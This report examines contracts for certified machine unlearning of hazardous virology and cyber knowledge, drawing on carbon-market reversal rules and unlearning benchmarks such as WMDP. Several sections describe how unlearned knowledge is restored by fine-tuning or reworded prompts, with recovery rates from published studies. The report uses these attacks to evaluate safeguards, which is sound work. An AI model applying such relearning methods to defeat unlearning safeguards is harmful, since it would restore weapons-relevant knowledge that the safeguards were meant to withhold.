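# Durability and reversal risk in contracts for certified machine unlearning

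## Unlearning, certificates and purchase contracts

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, specific knowledge. Researchers first pursued it so that companies could honour deletion requests under privacy law without rebuilding their whole models. More recently they have tried it on knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network.

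Suppose a government agency pays a firm to remove dangerous virology knowledge from a model. On delivery day the model scores no better than chance on a test of the subject, an independent certifier signs a statement of the result, and the agency pays. Three months later someone trains the model a little further on a few biology papers, and it can answer the questions again. The agency has lost most of what it paid for, even though nobody lied and the delivery-day test was accurate.

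Unlearned knowledge sometimes comes back without any further training. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled Microsoft Research study of models that appeared, on standard tests, to have forgotten specific information. When the researchers reworded the questions and used strategic prompts, they recovered the supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026). That figure is a maximum, not an average, but a buyer has to plan for the bad case.

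### Weights, fine-tuning and the two data sets

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict the next word of a text. Training starts with random weights. A program feeds in text, compares the model's prediction with the word that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more likely. After trillions of words, the weights hold a great deal of information about biology, law and other subjects, but not in an order that anyone can read. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that deleting information from a model is therefore unlike deleting it from a database, because nobody can cleanly locate the entry. The sure way to keep a paper on virus design from influencing a model is to train a new model from scratch without it, but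 this is often prohibitively expensive for today's largest models. Even then, the new model may work out some of what the paper contained, because models generalise beyond their training text.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. It is far cheaper than training from scratch, and companies routinely use it to fit a general model to their own work. Many unlearning methods use fine-tuning to remove unwanted knowledge, but further fine-tuning can restore that knowledge, which is a large part of the buyer's difficulty.

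An unlearning job needs two collections of data. The forget set is the material the model should lose, and the retain set is the material on which it must stay as good as before. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, give a formal version. Take the training data D, remove the forget set F, and call the remainder R. Training involves chance, so training on R alone would produce a range of possible models with some probability distribution P. Applying the unlearning procedure to the original model produces another distribution, Q. The procedure counts as an (ε, δ)-unlearner if, for every measurable event B,

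Q(B) ≤ e^ε · P(B) + δ and P(B) ≤ e^ε · Q(B) + δ.

Researchers call unlearning exact when ε and δ are both zero, which means the unlearned model is statistically indistinguishable from one that never saw F. Otherwise, they call it approximate. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) describes the same ideal as a model modified to behave as if it had never seen the data. Measuring the distance between P and Q directly is impractical for a large model, and Marino and colleagues note that researchers instead use substitutes such as accuracy scores and simulated attacks.

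Hazardous knowledge fits this scheme badly, because "how to make a virus more transmissible" is not a list of documents. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, had to approximate. Their biology forget set was a collection of relevant papers from PubMed, the database of biomedical research, and their retain set was a body of general Wikipedia text. The first version of their method, CUT, minimised a sum of two penalties:

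L = L_forget + α · L_retain.

The forget term pushed the model's internal activity on hazardous text towards that of a novice model. The retain term penalized any change on ordinary text, and α set the balance between the two. The method worked as intended on the hazardous questions, but it also badly damaged the model's knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. A vaccine developer who bought the treated model would notice the lost virology knowledge. The choice of retain set therefore belongs in the negotiation as much as the choice of what to forget.

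### Who holds the weights

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send text to the model through an interface called an API. Some developers also let customers fine-tune the model through the API, but the fine-tuning runs on the developer's machines and the developer can inspect the result. Anyone can download and alter the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

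How much of the buyer's problem anyone can fix depends on whether the model is closed or open. Li and colleagues left fine-tuning after unlearning outside their threat model, the set of attacks they meant to resist, because a closed provider can always apply unlearning again immediately before serving the model. That is a fair answer for a closed model, as long as the provider does so every time and nobody steals the weights. They conceded that their approach does not address relearning in open models, so a buyer cannot treat their low test scores as a promise about a downloadable model.

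Closed deployment also reduces the burden of unlearning on legitimate users. Ordinary customers get the unlearned model, while vetted virologists and security professionals get the original, an arrangement Li and colleagues call structured access. The provider then has to establish who its customers are and what they intend. A complete copy of the hazardous knowledge also stays on the provider's servers, so unlearning in this setting is partly access control.

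### WMDP and what it stands in for

Most claims about unlearning hazardous knowledge rest on one test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* contains 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so guessing earns about 25%. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) counts 1,273 biology and 408 chemistry questions, which leaves 1,987 for cybersecurity. In the same report, four untreated open models scored between 78.1% and 86.4% on the biology questions.

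Against that background, unlearning can look almost complete. Li and colleagues applied CUT to Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and its biology score fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell by only 1.5 points.

The test is called a "proxy" because publishing questions on real weapons knowledge would give that knowledge to the people it is supposed to stop, so the questions cover its precursors, neighbours and components instead. Li and colleagues checked this substitution using a private set of 122 biology questions they had removed as too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that scores on the public questions track scores on more dangerous ones, although both sets came from the same project and used the same format.

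It is weaker evidence about danger. Li and colleagues say that a model with a high score may lack the reasoning to combine what it knows into a working weapon. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which still used the chemistry questions in November 2026, warns that score differences do not directly establish differences in the capacity for misuse, since the test covers neither interactive help nor multi-step tasks. A low score does not establish safety either. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a model may combine seemingly harmless information for a harmful purpose, and that a developer cannot remove all the harmless pieces without ruining the model for honest users.

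A model can also score above chance through test-taking skill alone. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) gave three models only the answer options from the biology part, without the questions, and all three picked the right answer on 405 of the 1,273 items (31.81%). Three models guessing independently would all be right on about 20 items, so nearly all of this comes from clues in the wording of the options. A model that had lost all the relevant biology but could still spot those clues would get the 405 right, guess a quarter of the other 868 correctly, and score about 49%. A contract that required a score close to 25% on the full set would fail this model, but might pass one whose unlearning had only garbled its answers on the subject and left the knowledge in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* keeps the 868 remaining questions as a more robust subset, which a buyer would do well to name in the contract.

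### Four parties and three products

Such a purchase involves four parties. The method seller owns an unlearning technique. The model developer trained the model and, at least at first, controls its weights. The certifier tests the treated model and signs a statement of what it found. The buyer pays, and might be a government, a company that wants to deploy the model, or a charitable fund. One organisation can fill two of these roles. For example, a large AI company that treats its own model is both method seller and developer. However, a certifier's income should not depend on satisfying the seller.

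Companies already sell unlearning methods. Hirundo, which describes itself as a machine unlearning platform provider, announced in March 2026 that it had joined a Hewlett Packard Enterprise partner programme so that the programme's customers could use its tools on their own models. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that those tools make models "forget" poisoned, incorrect and malicious data. Removing such data is mostly quality control, which is quite different from removing weapons knowledge.

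A buyer might purchase a method, meaning software or a licence that it applies to models of its choice. The method can become obsolete, because one newly published attack can reverse the unlearning in every model treated with it. Or the buyer might purchase a treated model, a particular file of weights with a test report attached. The weights in that file will be the same in five years as when the certifier tested them, but somebody may fine-tune a copy of the model or find a better way to prompt it. The report then becomes a poor guide to what people can get out of the model, although it still describes the certifier's test accurately.

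The agency with the virology problem needed a continuing assurance. In this arrangement, a named party promises that the knowledge will stay below an agreed level for a stated period, even when a tester spends an agreed budget trying to restore it, and owes something if it does not. This costs more than a one-off sale because the seller takes on a risk that would otherwise stay with the buyer. It is also the only one of these purchases that requires the seller to deliver durability.

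### Paying in advance

Buyers can try to encourage development of a product that barely exists with an advance purchase commitment, more often called an advance market commitment, which is a promise to buy or subsidise the product if someone produces it. Pinsent (2024), in *How to start an advance market commitment*, summarises the main examples. In the best known, donors pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease in poorer countries. Gavi, the vaccine alliance that ran the scheme, required each manufacturer to commit to supplying a share of 200 million doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, the manufacturer got the same share of the fund. An independent committee first checked each vaccine against a published target profile. Frontier, a group of corporate buyers, borrowed the structure in 2022 to buy $1 billion of carbon removal by 2030,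 and later raised the total to $1.8 billion (Frontier, 2026, *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth*).

People disagree about how well such commitments produce new technology. Gavi estimated in June 2020 that the vaccine scheme would have prevented over 700,000 deaths by the end of that year, and Pinsent credits it with speeding development and distribution by about five years. The MSF Access Campaign (2020), part of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, objected that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on the market since 2000 and that price, not lack of research, kept it from poor countries. If MSF is right, the scheme is good evidence that advance money can expand the supply of an existing product, but much weaker evidence that it can produce a new one. Durable unlearning for open-weight models looks more like a new product, so Frontier is the closer precedent.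 Its results are still early. By October 2026, Frontier's *Progress* (2026) listed 1,835,427 tons under contract and 91,837 delivered, about 5%.

Bebbington (2024) explains in *Publishing Frontier's offtake agreement template* that the buyer owes payment on delivery, which occurs only when the supplier has certified the carbon removal and a third party has verified it and issued the credits. This protects the buyer from paying for carbon that nobody removed. An unlearning buyer could use the same arrangement, with a certifier as the third party. The buyer would then avoid paying for a method that never worked, but would still bear the risk that a working method later fails.

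Buyers of carbon credits already face that second exposure. A credit represents a ton of carbon dioxide kept out of the air, but that carbon dioxide can be released after the sale, for instance when a forest burns. Carbon markets call this a reversal and have spent years writing rules on who must monitor for it and who must make up the loss. Under an unlearning contract, the buyer likewise pays for a result that passes inspection but may later be undone. The causes are less alike, since forests often burn by accident, while hazardous knowledge mostly returns because someone sets out to restore it.

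### Whether such contracts exist

Web and news searches up to early December 2026 found no contract, tender or technical standard for certified unlearning. The searches did not cover tender databases directly, so they may have missed one. The nearest standards work is ISO's draft *Implementation guidance on de-identification of data used in Machine Learning (ML)*, which deals with making personal data anonymous and does not remove knowledge already in a model. A proposal on the website of the Bureau of Indian Standards mentions machine unlearning only to note that incomplete knowledge of what a model contains will limit it. Marino and colleagues list six ways unlearning might help companies comply with the European Union's AI Act, and for many of them find critical gaps between what the law would need and what the methods can do.

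AI developers already reassure musicians that a song can always be removed from a model later, Houghton (2026) reports in *Can AI Unlearn Music?*. In the same article, Chris Castle of MusicTechPolicy warns that a contractual promise to remove works from future training does not prove that an existing model has unlearned them. The closest thing found to an advance commitment is a reader's comment under Pinsent's summary, from 2024, which said that a group was considering one for AI safety credits. The durability periods, re-testing schedules and repayment terms in the following sections are therefore proposals based on carbon practice and experiments on unlearned models, and no buyer is known to have signed them.

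## How carbon removal defines durability and reversal

For years, carbon markets classed storage as either permanent or impermanent, usually drawing the line at 1,000 years or more because storage has to keep fossil carbon out of the air for about that long to count as long-term mitigation. Under that rule, an old forest that will probably stand for another 300 years gets the same label as a field the owner might plough next spring. *Buffer Pools & Beyond* (Gupton, Kuebbing et al., 2026), a white paper for SHIFT-CM, proposes replacing the two labels with a continuous scale of durability. SHIFT-CM is a joint initiative of Yale University and The Nature Conservancy on the science of forest and other ecosystem credits.

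They define durability as a length of time combined with the likelihood that the carbon stays stored for that long, so a complete statement of durability would be "sixty years, with a probability of 90%" rather than just "sixty years." They also distinguish four things that sellers and buyers tend to confuse. The durability threshold is how long a ton must stay out of the air for a particular claim about it to be true. Estimated durability is a forecast based on the risks of fire, drought, logging and so on. Guaranteed durability is how long somebody has promised to take responsibility for the ton, usually by contract (Trellis, a business publication, notes that another paper calls this "contracted durability"). Realized durability is how long the ton actually stayed out of the air.

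The storage period a seller guarantees can differ from the period it expects and from the period a buyer's claim requires. A seller can guarantee forty years for a forest it expects to last twenty, if it is willing to replace the lost storage. A buyer can accept that forty-year guarantee and then make a claim that requires a thousand years. The required period depends on the claim, because cancelling out the long-term warming from a ton of fossil carbon takes far longer storage than slowing the rise in temperature over the next few decades. Gupton and colleagues write that scientists and policymakers are only beginning to work out which storage periods serve which goals.

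Some of the people behind this vocabulary have a stake in it. The Nature Conservancy develops carbon projects and earns revenue from them, and the white paper states openly that nature-based credits should not be pushed out of the market. A sliding scale suits forests better than a threshold of 1,000 years. But the definitions do not themselves weaken the standard, since a buyer can still require 1,000 years, which most forest credits will not meet.

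### One forest credit, three outcomes

Gupton and colleagues illustrate the terms with three scenarios, to which this report adds invented numbers for clarity. Suppose a company buys one forest credit in 2026, guaranteed for 40 years, to 2066. It tells its shareholders that the ton of carbon dioxide will stay out of the air for 40 years, and tells its customers that it will stay out for 100 years.

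In the best case, the trees are still standing in 2126 and both claims turn out to be true. The company may never find this out, because markets rarely monitor a forest after the guarantee ends. Even with monitoring, all anyone can say about the realized durability of a forest that has not yet burned is that it is at least 100 years.

Suppose a fire releases the ton in 2046. Realized durability is 20 years, half of what the seller guaranteed. The forest is still being monitored, so someone notices the loss, and the responsible party supplies a replacement credit. The guarantee and the claim to the shareholders both hold, because the replacement ton covers the remaining 20 years. Nobody has promised anything about that ton after 2066, so no promise supports the claim to the customers beyond that date.

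If the fire comes in 2076 instead, realized durability is 50 years. The seller has kept its promise and owes nothing, but the 100-year claim is false. Without monitoring, the company may keep repeating it. Gupton and colleagues conclude that buyers who want to make claims beyond the guaranteed period must take on the responsibility themselves.

An unlearning buyer can end up in the same position. If nobody has yet broken a treated model, its realized durability is unknown, except that it is at least the time since treatment. A seller can also fully honour a two-year guarantee when the buyer has given the public assurances that assume ten years.

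### The storage equation

The most detailed recent rules for deciding when a reversal has happened and how big it is come from the United Nations. Article 6.4 of the Paris Agreement set up a UN market in which projects earn credits for cutting or removing emissions. A Supervisory Body runs the market with advice from a Methodological Expert Panel. On 10 October 2025 the Supervisory Body adopted a standard, *Addressing non-permanence and reversals in mechanism methodologies*, published by the secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC). The standard applies to forests, soils, biochar (a charcoal that holds carbon), building materials, underground storage and anything else from which stored gas could escape. It does not cover wind farms, because the coal they displace stays in the ground.

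UNFCCC defines a reversal as a net loss of credited storage, added up across all the places where the project stores carbon, over the period that one monitoring report covers. A fire on one hillside is therefore no reversal if growth elsewhere in the project more than makes up for it. The calculation is

ΔS = Σ [(P_end − P_start) − (B_end − B_start)].

P is the carbon in the project, B is the carbon that would have been there without it (the baseline), and the sum runs over every carbon store, such as trees and soil. A reversal has occurred if ΔS is negative in any report after the first, and its size is the absolute value of ΔS. A negative ΔS in the first report does not count, because the project has not yet received any credits to reverse.

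If a forest grows from 1,000 to 1,300 tons in its first period, on land where trees would have grown from 1,000 to 1,100 tons without the project, then ΔS = 300 − 100 = 200. The project can earn up to 200 credits, before deductions for things like its own transport emissions. In the next period, a fire cuts the forest to 1,250 tons while the baseline rises to 1,150, so ΔS = −50 − 50 = −100. The forest lost only 50 tons, but the reversal is 100 tons because the land would have gained 50 without the project. If there had been no fire and the forest had grown slowly to 1,320 tons, ΔS would have been 20 − 50 = −30, which is also a reversal.

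An unlearning contract needs a similar subtraction. Fine-tuning a model on a few new biology papers will teach it some virology even if it never knew any, and the seller should not be liable for that knowledge.

A project never has to replace more credits than it earned. UNFCCC's *Elements related to non-permanence and reversals for inclusion in relevant regulatory documents*, a companion note to the standard, describes a store that falls from 30 tons to 10 while the baseline stays at 20. The equation yields −20, but the project earned credits only for the 10 tons above the baseline, so it has to replace only those 10. It then earns no new credits until its storage is back above 20 tons. When measuring a loss, projects must also report the upper end of a 90% uncertainty interval, so an estimate of 100 tons, give or take 20, counts as 120. Greater uncertainty therefore increases the loss a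 seller must report, which gives the seller a reason to measure well.

Once a project stops earning credits, the formula changes to

ΔS_PC = Σ (P_end − P_credit),

where P_credit is the amount in store at the end of the last crediting period. The baseline has gone. This errs against the seller where the forest would have shrunk without the project, and in the seller's favour where the forest would have kept growing, an exception that UNFCCC acknowledges and leaves to the detailed rules for each project type. Taken literally, the formula has another quirk. If a forest that held 1,500 tons drops to 1,450 and stays there, every later report will find the same 50 tons missing, so anyone who copies it into a contract should add a rule against charging for one loss twice.

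The equation also leaves out harm unrelated to escaping carbon. A plant that captures carbon dioxide from the air may emit more through its power supply than it stores underground. The UNFCCC calls that shortfall a crediting deficit and subtracts it from the project's future credits, but nobody has to compensate for any deficit that remains when crediting ends. The closest equivalent in unlearning is collateral damage, such as CUT's damage to introductory virology. This is not a reversal, so it needs its own contract clause.

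### Avoidable and unavoidable reversals

The UNFCCC classes a reversal as avoidable if the project's operators could influence or control its cause, and as unavoidable if they could not. Avoidable causes include felling the trees, neglecting the site, breaking the law, going bankrupt and failing to carry out the agreed safety plan. Unavoidable causes include wildfires, droughts, earthquakes, war, terrorism and changes in the law that stop a project from protecting its carbon. If a loss has both kinds of cause, the project has to split the tonnage between them.

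The mechanism first covers both avoidable and unavoidable reversals from a shared reserve of credits, called a buffer pool, but the project must replace any credits used to cover an avoidable reversal. According to Gupton and colleagues, carbon standards outside the UN mostly assign responsibility in a similar way, though they differ on which reversals count as avoidable. A bankrupt project would still owe the credits but could not replace them, and Gupton and colleagues expect the standards body to end up covering such losses.

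If a project's risk assessment did not identify the cause of a reversal, the UNFCCC treats the reversal as avoidable unless the project can justify another label, such as by showing a clear case of force majeure. A project may have to put more credits into the reserve if it names a risk, but it must cover the loss itself if it leaves the risk out. This default is the most important part of the classification for unlearning, because a treated model is most likely to fail through an attack that nobody had thought of at the time of sale. Under the carbon rule, the seller would normally be responsible for that failure.

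Two other entries conflict when applied to a model. The UNFCCC counts a reversal as unavoidable if it results from illegal action by outsiders whom the project could not control by legal means. It counts a reversal as avoidable if somebody intentionally uses a product in a way that releases its carbon, such as burning timber that had been stored in a building. A person who downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on biology papers seems closer to the second case. Fine-tuning is an ordinary and usually legal use of such a model, so a seller could not easily claim that the reversal was unavoidable, like one caused by a wildfire.

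UNFCCC loosens the rules for projects that have no control over the carbon. Its example is a scheme that gives households more efficient stoves so that they burn less wood from a public forest a few kilometres away, which neither the scheme nor the households manage. The rules for such projects may replace the usual monitoring and reporting with an alternative if the forest is outside the project's site, nobody can trace changes in the forest to the project, and the alternative still compensates in full for any reversals. In UNFCCC's *Reversal Risk Assessment*, a draft from mid-2026, stove projects are expected to do no monitoring of reversals. In exchange, the mechanism would cancel their reserve credits at the outset to cover losses that nobody will track. The developer of an open-weight model also has no control over the copies, but anyone can test a copy, so the developer could not argue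 that the loss is untraceable.

### Reports, and what happens when they do not arrive

Each project must file a monitoring report at least once per interval, which is set at one to five years depending on the project type. The UNFCCC allows longer intervals where measurement is expensive or change is slow to appear, as with soil carbon. Every project also files a short annual report by 31 March that lists any events in the past year that could have released carbon, or states that there were none and gives the basis for saying so.

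The deadlines are shorter after an actual event. The project's operators must notify the UN secretariat within 30 days of learning of the event, and the secretariat then freezes nearly all dealings in the project's credits. A preliminary assessment of whether a reversal occurred is due within 90 days of the event's end. If one did, a full report on its size and cause is due within 365 days of the event's end. An auditor has to verify the preliminary assessment only if the operators conclude that no reversal occurred.

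| Report | Due | If it is still missing after a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary assessment | 90 days after the event ends | After 60 days, the event counts as a reversal and a full report is required |
| Monitoring report | Every one to five years, and within 365 days of an event that caused a reversal | After 180 days, every credit issued so far counts as reversed |
| Annual reversal report | 31 March | After 90 days, every credit issued so far counts as reversed |

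The consequences in the last column are severe. A project with 50,000 credits that never submits its annual form is treated as having suffered an avoidable reversal of 50,000 tons, even if every tree is standing. The procedure allows some leniency, including an automatic 90-day extension when no auditor is available. The severity is justified because a milder rule would give a seller with bad news a reason not to report it. An unlearning buyer would face the same problem if a developer declined to submit its model for an agreed re-test, and the contract could likewise treat the missed re-test as a full reversal. These deadlines come from the companion note. The Supervisory Body agreed to them in October 2025 and asked its staff to draft them into the mechanism's project rules for a later decision, so as a precedent they lack a long record of enforcement.

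### When monitoring can stop

Monitoring continues after a project has stopped earning credits. Once a minimum period has passed, which depends on the type of project, its operators can ask to stop monitoring if they show that the risk of reversal is negligible, meaning that the expected loss over at least the next 100 years stays below a set percentage of all the credits the project has received. They have to model every reasonably foreseeable risk, lean towards pessimistic assumptions, use the unfavourable end of a 95% uncertainty interval and check that the result holds when the assumptions change. The public then has 30 days to comment. If the request fails, the project has to wait three years before trying again. Operators can instead pay to end their duties, either by cancelling enough credits to cover all those the project was ever issued or by having an insurer or guarantor take over.

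The adopted standard does not set the percentage of credited tons that a project may lose over a century. In a draft, UNFCCC's *Addressing non-permanence and reversals*, the expert panel had asked the Supervisory Body to pick a figure between 0.5% and 2.5%, which would allow a project with 100,000 credits to lose 500 to 2,500 tons. The panel described the choice as a policy decision that science could not make. A lower figure gives more confidence but requires projects to monitor for longer, while a higher one leaves more risk with the shared reserve. The Supervisory Body left the figure to the rules for each project type, guided by a risk assessment tool that did not yet exist.

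By mid-2026 that tool was a draft, and its first version covered only clean cooking and similar projects, with forestry, underground storage and biochar to follow. The panel had good data on natural risks from satellite records of global forest loss, which researchers projected forward in eight-kilometre squares. For losses that people cause, it could find no peer-reviewed study or other analysis that gave a clear basis for prediction. People also cause most returns of hazardous knowledge, so a seller who wants to stop testing because the risk has become negligible would need a kind of forecast that carbon experts could not find, even with decades of data on logging and land clearance.

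The standard is also being revised. The second version of UNFCCC's *Addressing non-permanence and reversals in mechanism methodologies*, a draft dated 3 July 2026, extends the rules from single projects to programmes that can include any number of small projects, and applies the risk tool to each of those projects. It does not change the equations, the default on unforeseen causes, the interval of one to five years or the 100-year test. According to UNFCCC's *Revision of methodological standards and tools for application to programme of activities*, the revision is meant to let the Supervisory Body approve rules for programmes such as household stoves, and further work may be needed to settle how programmes monitor and compensate for reversals. UNFCCC's *Fourteenth meeting of the Methodological Expert Panel* (2026) records that the panel sent both the revision and the risk tool out for public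 comment, so neither had been adopted by then.

### The dispute over the adopted text

Carbon Market Watch, a campaign group, accused the Supervisory Body in October 2025 of overruling its own experts under pressure from the industry. The expert panel's draft required a project to continue monitoring until it showed negligible risk or covered all possible future losses. The adopted text adds an easier option, which lets monitoring end after a period that the rules for each project type will set. Carbon Market Watch expects a race to the bottom, in which the first short period to win approval becomes the one that everybody else asks for. Of 72 submissions on the standard, the group counted 55 from parties with a financial interest in carbon credits. Five came from independent parties, all of which favoured strong rules.

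IETA (2025), an emissions trading association, welcomed the same decision. With 12 other organisations, it had urged the Supervisory Body to reject the draft, which it believed would have excluded nature-based and land-based projects from the market. But it describes the change much as Carbon Market Watch does, saying that the length of monitoring and the risk thresholds are now decided for each project type.

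Neither side describes the draft quite accurately. Carbon Market Watch calls the panel's recommendation unanimous, but the draft's cover note records that the panel did not reach full consensus. One member objected that indefinite monitoring, frequent reports and sudden freezes on trading would keep land-based projects out. The others replied that an earlier standard on removals already required these things and that they had no mandate to rewrite it. Carbon Pulse's *Carbon Market Integrity*, a comment piece from the panel's side, makes the same defence. The draft did not bar forests, so IETA's word "excluded" is a prediction about cost. The panel had also added concessions for forests, such as letting projects ignore small losses that regrowth would soon cover.

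The prediction is still plausible. A forest in a fire-prone region would struggle to show a loss of under 2.5% in a century, so its owner would have to monitor it indefinitely or spend a great deal on replacement credits. Carbon Market Watch would answer that a project that cannot afford to guarantee its storage should not sell credits against fossil emissions, and it has the better argument on that narrower point. Its claim that scientists agree about permanence is weaker. Croft (2025), writing for the Climate Trust, which has its own interest in the market, reports that over 40 climate scientists signed an open letter against rigid definitions of permanence such as 1,000 years or more. But the panel had asked for a 100-year test, so the letter is a weak argument against its draft.

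It is not yet known whether the race to the bottom will happen. The panel's agenda in June 2026 covered landfill gas, renewable electricity and cooking projects, but not forestry. A buyer of machine unlearning faces the same trade-off when choosing a guarantee period. If the period is too long, no honest seller will bid, but if each seller can propose its own, the shortest will tend to win.

### How other standards define durable storage

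There is no agreed period outside the UN market either. *Definitions and mechanisms for managing durability and reversals in standards and procurers* (Arcusa and Hagood, 2024) compares the rules of 29 organisations that write carbon standards and one large buyer of carbon removal. The most common contractual definition of durable storage was 100 years, but definitions ranged from 10 years to more than 100. The rules included six mechanisms for making storage durable and four for dealing with reversals. The paper finds that no single mechanism works for every carbon removal method or keeps carbon stored for as long as the climate requires.

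These definitions differ partly because some serve purposes other than slowing climate change. Because they differ, a buyer learns almost nothing from the word "durable" on a certificate unless the number of years is attached. Arcusa and Hagood also found that standard setters have trouble safely ending the duty to monitor, and that definitions of durable storage are being extended beyond what contracts can manage. The value of a hundred-year promise depends on how likely it is that somebody will still be there to keep it, and most of the companies that might sell unlearning are only a few years old.

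## What an unlearning certificate can state

People use the word "unlearning" for several different claims, and it has no common unit like the ton of carbon dioxide that carbon auditors count. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers overuse the word and should keep it for the deletion of a specified set of training data. They class the WMDP benchmark as a measure of suppressed capability, because a lower score on it does not correspond to deleting any defined part of the training data.

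A certifier could sign three different statements about the agency's treated virology model. A behaviour certificate would state that the model does not show virology knowledge when asked. A removal certificate would state that the knowledge is no longer in the weights. A retraining certificate would state that the model is nearly indistinguishable, in the (ε, δ) sense, from one retrained without certain documents. A model can earn the behaviour certificate with all of that knowledge still in its weights. It can even earn the retraining certificate and still explain how to make a virus more transmissible.

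### What the model shows when asked

A behaviour certificate is a statistical claim about a stated set of prompts. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) works out a version for image generators. The certifier runs n prompts, counts the failures, adds an allowance for sampling error and for mistakes by the software that does the counting, and reports an upper limit on the failure rate with a level of confidence. If μ is the true rate and μ̂ the observed one, the sampling part rests on the bound

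Pr(μ − μ̂ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

A certifier needs about 5,760 prompts to be 99% confident that the true rate is at most two percentage points above the observed rate. The allowance for counting mistakes is additional.

Such a certificate is cheap and easy to check, and for a closed model it may be all the buyer needs. But the rate is an average over prompts the certifier chose, while someone who wants virus instructions will look for the prompts that work. More testing of the same kind does not solve this. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. It treats a model as a backbone that builds an internal representation of the text and a decoder that turns it into words. Making the decoder insensitive to a subject can remove almost all information about that subject from the output, but the amount left in the internal representation depends only on the backbone and stays above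 zero whatever happens to the decoder.

### Hidden knowledge and removed knowledge

The standard test for whether knowledge is hidden or removed comes from Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They start with a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. (It was 1948.) Imagine that the true answer had been 1949, and that a developer had trained a model on that world's text and then applied the unlearning procedure. If the procedure really removes the fact, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way from those in the actual world. Write Y for the answer, θ for the trained weights and U for the unlearning procedure. Removal is complete if and only if

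I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can retrain a large model in many imaginary worlds, so Deeb and Roger built a test that approximates this. They collected independent facts, meaning that knowing some of them does not help anyone guess the rest. They made the model unlearn all of these facts, then split the facts at random into two sets, T and V. An attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model on T and then tests it on V. Since T contains no information about V, any knowledge of V that the model regains must still have been in its weights after unlearning. Training on T can recover V because the unlearning suppressed both sets in the same way, so undoing the suppression for one tends to undo it for the other.

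Their main model was Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters. They used four datasets: dates of twentieth-century events, groups of subjects from the MMLU exam, WMDP questions filtered to reduce overlap, and invented people with random birth years. Each split held 157 questions. Four splits (628 questions) formed T and one formed V, and they averaged the results over two choices of V. They unlearned from plain text but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so a method could not succeed by disrupting the model's performance in only one format.

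They compared three unlearning methods. Gradient difference trains the model away from the forget set and towards the retain set. RMU, which Li and colleagues developed after CUT, disrupts the model's internal activity on hazardous text. The last method simply trains the model on wrong answers. For the main results, Deeb and Roger used only runs that cost the model at most 5% of its accuracy on the retain set. In the relearning test they tried six learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights), made six passes through T, and kept the best score. They then calculated

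recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T) ÷ (accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T).

For knowledge from pretraining, the large first stage in which a model learns from general text, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Each result is based on 314 answers, so sampling error could move an accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points, too little to change the conclusion. Even when RMU was applied so strongly on the dates dataset that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining still brought back much of the forgotten material.

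The result was different for the invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had to teach the model by fine-tuning before they could unlearn them. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but fell below 35% for the other two methods. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) reports a similar contrast in models that handle both images and text. Under unlearning, those models lost facts added by fine-tuning much faster than facts from pretraining. A seller who demonstrates a method on facts added by fine-tuning is therefore showing it under favorable conditions.

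A high recovery rate shows that the knowledge was still there. Knowledge could also remain despite a low rate if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, so that training on T would not release V. Deeb and Roger tried to build a hard case of this. They taught the birthdays by changing only the first half of the model's layers, then unlearned them by changing only the second half, which left the knowledge in place. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%. This is encouraging for the test, although they are unsure how far it applies to hiding that arises naturally. The test also needs independent facts, so it cannot cover a skill such as coding, where practice on some problems helps with others.

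A certifier therefore cannot honestly sign a full removal certificate. It can certify only that a named attack with a named budget failed to bring the knowledge back. This weaker statement is still useful because methods now differ widely in how well they resist such attacks. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the same test on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, where their original model scored 57.6%. RMU reduced the score to 28.7%, but retraining on T raised it to 54.6%. With their best combination of methods, the score after retraining was 31.6%.

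### The formal guarantee

A retraining certificate is based on the (ε, δ) inequalities given earlier. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) sets ε to 1 and δ to 0.00001. With those values, an outcome with a 1% chance in the retrained model has at most about a 2.7% chance in the unlearned one. *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025) explains δ as a small probability that the strict limit may fail.

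This guarantee appeals to buyers mainly because it includes durability. It is based on differential privacy, a theory of how to limit what a computation reveals about any single record, in which later processing cannot weaken a guarantee. If the unlearned model is nearly indistinguishable from one that never saw the documents, the two will remain so after the same fine-tuning, whatever text an attacker uses. The attacker therefore gains almost nothing by starting from the unlearned model instead of the other.

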